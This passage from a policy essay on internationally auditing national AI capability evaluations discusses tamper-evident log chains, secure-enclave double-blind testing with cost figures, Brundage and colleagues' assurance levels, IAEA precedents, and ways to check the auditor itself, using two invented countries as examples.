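An auditor can hold an institute to its records without reading most of them. Suppose the institute's software computes a digital fingerprint H(L) of each log L when a run ends, and links the fingerprints in a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(Lᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the chain's code after run i, so each code depends on every earlier log. The institute sends the latest code to the auditor every evening. The auditor can't work out from the code what the logs contain, but months later it can ask for a particular log, such as that of run 212. The institute then shows that log and the fingerprints of the others, and the auditor recalculates the chain. If someone has edited or deleted a log since the institute sent the code, the result won't match the code the auditor holds.

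In Sudmark, the chain would include the run with 27 successes if the engineers did it on a connected machine. The auditor would see that the institute kept testing for two weeks after the run it reported, and could ask to read the logs from those weeks. But the engineers could also work on a machine outside the chain, and the chain can't correct a log that was false when the software recorded it.

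To find missing runs, the auditor would have to account for all the computing the institute used. Brundage and colleagues call for this at their higher levels of assurance, and for tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at the highest. They describe such logging but report no working prototype, so its cost for an evaluator with long agent tests is unknown.

### Running an agreed test inside a sealed machine

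Secure hardware offers a way to rerun a test without either side showing its secrets to the other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented machine.
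2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides compare this with the software they expected.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it and sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it.
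5. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key.

The code itself may be secret, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. Adding two tables of numbers is allowed, for example, because it can't send anything out of the enclave.

Britain's institute and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the run itself took under two hours. Each side could refuse any computation, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. But the trial was a rehearsal with no real secrets to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset.

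The best cost measurements come from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model, in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Enclave | Similar machine without an enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
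| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test (%) | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the similar machine and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. At those rates, one hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would cost $2,900 instead of $60 and take most of a year. The sealed test also gave a lower score, partly because the model had to be compressed to fit. An auditor who used this set-up could therefore itself under-elicit the model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

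In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave of that kind. The research institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used a private set on harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies. OpenMined built the software, so it isn't a neutral source. AVERI's staff read and marked the replies, which gave them much more to check than a score alone.

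Trask and colleagues say the extra computing is less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and they didn't measure it in the pilot. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal, because it owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. This arrangement is better than sending Google the questions openly, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between governments that suspect each other.

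An enclave protects its users only if the chip's maker and the cloud provider don't work together against them. The prototypes used American hardware and American clouds, and China would have reason to doubt that these companies could refuse a request from the US government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

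None of these trials covered an agent working through a long hacking task. The largest frontier models also need many connected chips, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave to future work. For now, an auditor could use enclaves to rerun short question tests. Even a perfect enclave would have certified Norland's score of six successes out of fifty, because the institute did run that test on that model and get that result.

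### How access limits what an audit can claim

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tie the confidence of an audit to the access behind it. They wrote them for companies, and the costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Typical access | What the audit could find | What it would still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents, usually for weeks | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
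| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews, over months | Careless testing; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, including weights, and any record or person, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
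| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor examining a government at AAL-1 would miss the faults in both invented countries unless its own elicitation was unusually good. At AAL-2 the auditor would read some logs and repeat some tests, so it would have a fair chance of finding Norland's cut-off outputs. It might also find Sudmark's better run if its sample included that run. But an auditor at this level assumes that its host isn't actively deceiving it, so it would need at least AAL-3 to certify that no minister had interfered.

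In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. An auditor that started work today could therefore promise to find incompetence and carelessness, but not a determined government's lies. A state can hide things that a company can't, because it controls the secrecy laws and the border, so the same access would probably justify less confidence in a national audit than in a company audit.

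The auditor should state on the certificate what level of access it had and what it requested but didn't get. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A government could nearly always cite national security, so the auditor would need someone with security clearance to look at the disputed item and decide whether the reason was genuine.

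The price also matters for small institutes. An audit at AAL-3 could cost several million dollars a year, while the whole American testing centre gets $10 million.

### What the IAEA's practice shows

Trager and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as evidence that an international body can keep secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to use information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the material, punished breaches and improved its physical and computer security. A government could also brief the director general and a few chosen officials privately. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in a 2019 article that these protections led states to share more. Carnegie also co-wrote the AI proposal with Trager.

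This is decent evidence that governments will trust an international body with secrets under strict rules. But states that gave the agency intelligence about Iraq were exposing another country's programme, and they chose what to share. An AI auditor would ask a government for secrets about its own companies and its testers' mistakes. The increase in sharing also doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

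Trager and colleagues note that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the claims only of states without nuclear weapons, which leaves out the countries with the most to hide. The AI auditor, by contrast, would most need access to the United States and China, which lead the field. Trager and colleagues expect that leading states will sometimes refuse to share information even where the public would benefit.

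### Testing models directly

An international body could also test the models itself, without the national evaluators. A deputy minister in Sudmark could then do much less to soften the verdict, and every developer would face the same tasks and budgets. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to lift inspections, which would be less credible if the building's owner did them. One strong team would also be cheaper than ten weak ones. Mainly for this reason, the 2023 proposal offers direct monitoring of firms to states that ask for it.

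Secrecy is the main objection to making this the rule. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to react faster than an international body modelled on the IAEA, because that body would refer violations to the UN Security Council, where politics would interfere. And if a single global tester failed to draw out a model's abilities, there would be no scores from other governments to reveal the mistake.

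However, better enclaves would weaken the secrecy objection. If an auditor can rerun a test without learning the weights, an international body could run the original test under the same protection. Elicitation would still reveal a lot about the model, because engineers spend weeks reading its replies and changing settings, often with the developer's help.

The two approaches could be combined. National evaluators would do the elicitation and give the main verdict, and the international auditor would run a few sealed tests on every frontier model. If Sudmark's evaluators called a model harmless but it scored high on the sealed tests, the auditor would know which files to ask for. A low score would be much weaker evidence, since the auditor would have done little to draw out what the model could do.

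### Checking the auditor

The auditor could itself be incompetent or biased, and its members would need a way to find out. Its engineers should take the same practical examination and proficiency tests as national testers. Someone outside the auditor should prepare the items. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself at AAL-3, and that several teams, chosen independently of one another, be used at AAL-4.

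Neutrality is harder to secure. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use the auditor to learn about rival countries' companies. They suggest a board with seats for the states that lead in AI, as the IAEA's board has for advanced nuclear states, balanced by seats for other countries, technical experts and civil society. They also suggest electing staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Leading states would be more likely to join if they had seats, but they would then supervise the body that grades them. The board could set the budget and standards but have no power to change findings. Quotas might make the staff more representative, but they could exclude a good elicitation engineer whose region had already filled its quota.

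States could also keep their own checks on other countries' evaluations. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' aviation oversight separately from ICAO, and a government with a strong AI institute could do the same for AI evaluations. If its result differed from the international auditor's, other members would have a reason to ask why. Trager and colleagues warn that such national checks could make the international certificate less valuable. A smaller club of friendly countries would share secrets more easily, but countries outside it would have little reason to accept its verdicts.

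The oversight body could also test the auditor by hiding a few errors in an old evaluation volunteered by a member state. The auditor would review the files as part of its normal work. A good result would show that the auditor's staff can find mistakes, but not whether they go easy on the country that pays the largest share of the budget. To learn that, the oversight body would have to read the auditor's drafts and messages about that country, and the country would have to clear the people who read them.
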